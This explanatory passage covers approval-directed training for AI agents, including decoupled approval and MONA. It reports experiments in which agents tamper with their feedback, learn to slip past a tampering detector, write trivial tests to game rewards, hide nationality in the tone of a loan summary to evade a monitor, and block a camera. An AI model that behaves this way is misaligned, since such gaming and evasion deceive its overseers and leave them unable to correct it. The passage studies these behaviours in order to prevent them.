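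| Option | How often the person does it | Overseer's rating out of 10 | Blocks the camera counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the pile collapse | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Stack three blocks slowly | Never | 8 | 3 |
| Hold up the photograph | Never | 0 | 10 |

Training an agent to copy a person stacking blocks favours an attempt in which the stack collapses. Training it to maximise the number of stacked blocks a camera counts favours showing the camera a photograph of a stack. An approval-directed agent stacks the blocks slowly, because the overseer can approve of an action they have never taken themselves.

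An approval-directed agent also differs from one that maximises the overseer's future ratings. The latter might flatter the overseer now to raise later ratings. An approval-directed agent's choice depends on how the overseer, as they are now, would rate the flattery, and they would probably rate it low if they understood its purpose.

The agent can still plan ahead, as long as the overseer does. An overseer who knows that a robot must fetch blocks before stacking them will rate fetching highly, even though fetching adds nothing to the pile. TAMER and COACH also rely on their trainers to plan ahead.

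Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that training on such ratings, unlike training with log-loss, can concentrate on the choices that matter, because an overseer can rate the options about equally where the choice hardly matters.

As the example of the narrow cliff road showed, the ratings should ideally reflect what the learner will do next, not what a skilled driver would do. Uesato and colleagues suspect that people would find it unnatural to give such ratings, because the ratings have to change as the learner improves.

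### Ratings the agent can tamper with

An agent may be able to interfere with an overseer's rating before it reaches the training program. For example, a cleaning robot can either clean, which its overseer rates 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the rating the overseer enters, so the program records 1 for cleaning and 10 for pressing the button. If the robot does each half the time, the policy gradient pushes towards the button with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 2.25.

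*Decoupled approval* solves this by asking the overseer about a different action from the one the robot carries out. The policy generates two actions independently. The robot carries out one, a, and the overseer rates the other, k, known as the query. If δ(s,k) is the overseer's true rating and c is the amount that tampering adds, the average update is

E[(δ(s,k) + c) ∇ln π(k|s)] = E[δ(s,k) ∇ln π(k|s)] + E[c] × E[∇ln π(k|s)]

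The amount c depends on what the robot does, not on the query, so the last term factors into two averages. The second is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not change the policy gradient. In the example, the robot presses the button half the time, which raises the average rating of both kinds of query by 5. Queries about cleaning then average 6 and queries about the button average 5, so training pushes towards cleaning with a strength of 0.25, as it would without tampering.

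The overseer could also prevent the problem by rating every action before the robot carries it out, but would then have to keep up with the robot. With decoupled approval, the overseer can rate the queries later.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent collected small apples worth 1 each and could unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, so the agent could change its feedback by moving a block. The table shows how often the agent tampered under each method and its average true return.

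| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Behavioural cloning, feedback out of reach | 8% | 14.0 |

The agents whose feedback was out of reach had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6–8% is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance. The agent trained with decoupled approval moved them at about that rate. The agent that received approval for its own actions moved the blocks mainly when it came across them on the way to the apples. It had no reason to look for them, because a higher rating later did not count towards an earlier step.

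The detector identified an ordinary agent's tampering almost perfectly, but the agent trained against it eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

The fall from 78% to 18% is not due to approval alone, because the approval agents also had better feedback. Their ratings came from a network that had already learned the task with access to the true rewards. The fall from 18% to 6% better isolates the effect of decoupling. In a second pair of agents, based on a different learning algorithm, the rate fell from 26% to 12%. Each result averages only two runs, and each run took about 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate.

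The proof also requires tampering to raise all ratings equally. It would not cover a robot that persuaded its overseer that persuasion was good, because this would raise the rating of persuasion in particular. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings.

### MONA

Behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want is known as *reward hacking*. Some hacks take several steps, with early steps that pay off only because of later ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent these without anyone having to detect them. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". At each step, training maximises

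immediate reward + overseer's forecast of the action's future value

Training on approval of single actions ignores rewards from later steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning includes them, so it can reinforce an early action because of a later success that the overseer did not foresee and might not understand.

In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The first step earned a reward for correct tests, however thorough they were. The second earned a reward for the share of tests passed. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The total reward is 0.7 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests. MONA favours neither, because the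 reward it uses for the first step is 0.1 in both cases.

The results followed this pattern in ten runs of each method. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, every test used a list already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It had a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether the first step received credit for the second.

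Farquhar and colleagues prompted the model to be a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They say the prompt may have affected what the model explored and learned.

In the second test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The data were biased so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for making that decision and −1 otherwise, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

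MONA scored roughly 0.4, and ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher. The monitor penalised both by less than 0.002 out of 1. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones.

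The monitor may not have caused this secrecy. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still used tone instead. They suggest that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality. The test shows that ordinary training can create a hidden channel, but it is weaker evidence that pressure from a monitor creates one.

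The third test used a small grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole for 1 point each. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera could score twice. With an accurate forecast, an agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box, as intended. Agents that optimised over more steps learned to block the camera. MONA also removed the behaviour from an agent that initially blocked the camera every time, so it can correct this behaviour as well as prevent an agent from discovering it.

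An auction test of MONA was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected two agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but did not settle on it, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

### What the overseer must not see

The forecast has to come from the overseer's judgement of the plan, not from the plan's actual results. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast in the loan test with an actual result. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to pass on nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to tone.

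AggreVaTe has the same risk. The demonstrator finishes each episode, so AggreVaTe can reward an action that leads the demonstrator to complete a hack without realising it.

Consulting better forecasters can also reintroduce the problem. If an overseer used a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was valuable.

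### What MONA gives up

MONA can do better than copying the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecast equals the return the overseer would earn from then on, the trained agent does at least as well as the overseer in every situation. Like AggreVaTe with a mediocre demonstrator, MONA can learn a turn that the overseer recognises as better but never takes.

MONA cannot easily learn a plan whose first step makes sense only to someone who knows the rest. Suppose a driver can spend 2 minutes collecting a permit for a restricted road that saves 8 minutes. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover that the detour saves 6 minutes overall. If the overseer has never heard of the restricted road, they forecast a loss of 2 minutes, and MONA avoids the detour. The feature that prevents the agent from learning to block a camera also prevents it from learning a good plan that nobody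 foresaw.

Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have great difficulty finding a move like move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead. They intended MONA for later systems whose plans people could not reliably evaluate.

A developer can compromise by letting the agent optimise over a few steps instead of one. In the grid test, this helped when the forecast was noisy. The agent then needed to look further ahead to do the task at all, but some settings still gave good performance without the hack.

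MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. A language model can still flatter a user in one reply, or write a program that recognises the known tests and returns the expected answers. An agent may also keep a multi-step hack that it learned before MONA training if the new rewards do not discourage it.

### Can the overseer keep up?

Approval-directed agents depend on an overseer who can judge every action. An agent that considered one plan a second for 16 hours a day would need about 21 million judgements a year. People cannot make that many, so a trained network has to predict their ratings, which brings back the risk of over-optimisation.

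The overseer's knowledge is another limit. If an agent proposes an experiment that depends on physics the overseer has never learned, even an accurate prediction of their approval is weak evidence that the experiment will work. More time to think or help from advisers would improve the overseer's judgements, but each judgement would take more work, and an AI adviser would itself need oversight.

Human behaviour offers some evidence that approval can guide a capable planner without a supervisor watching. Someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to deceive that friend into thinking they are honest too, even if the trick would certainly succeed, because they imagine the friend would disapprove. But they can be wrong about what the friend would disapprove of, and nothing corrects the mistake if they never speak to the friend.

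Shorter steps make each action easier to check but its value harder to forecast. An overseer can see exactly what a single keystroke does without knowing whether it is a good one. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that people can evaluate accurately. They warn that a safe step for a very capable system may have to be quite short, and nobody yet knows how short.
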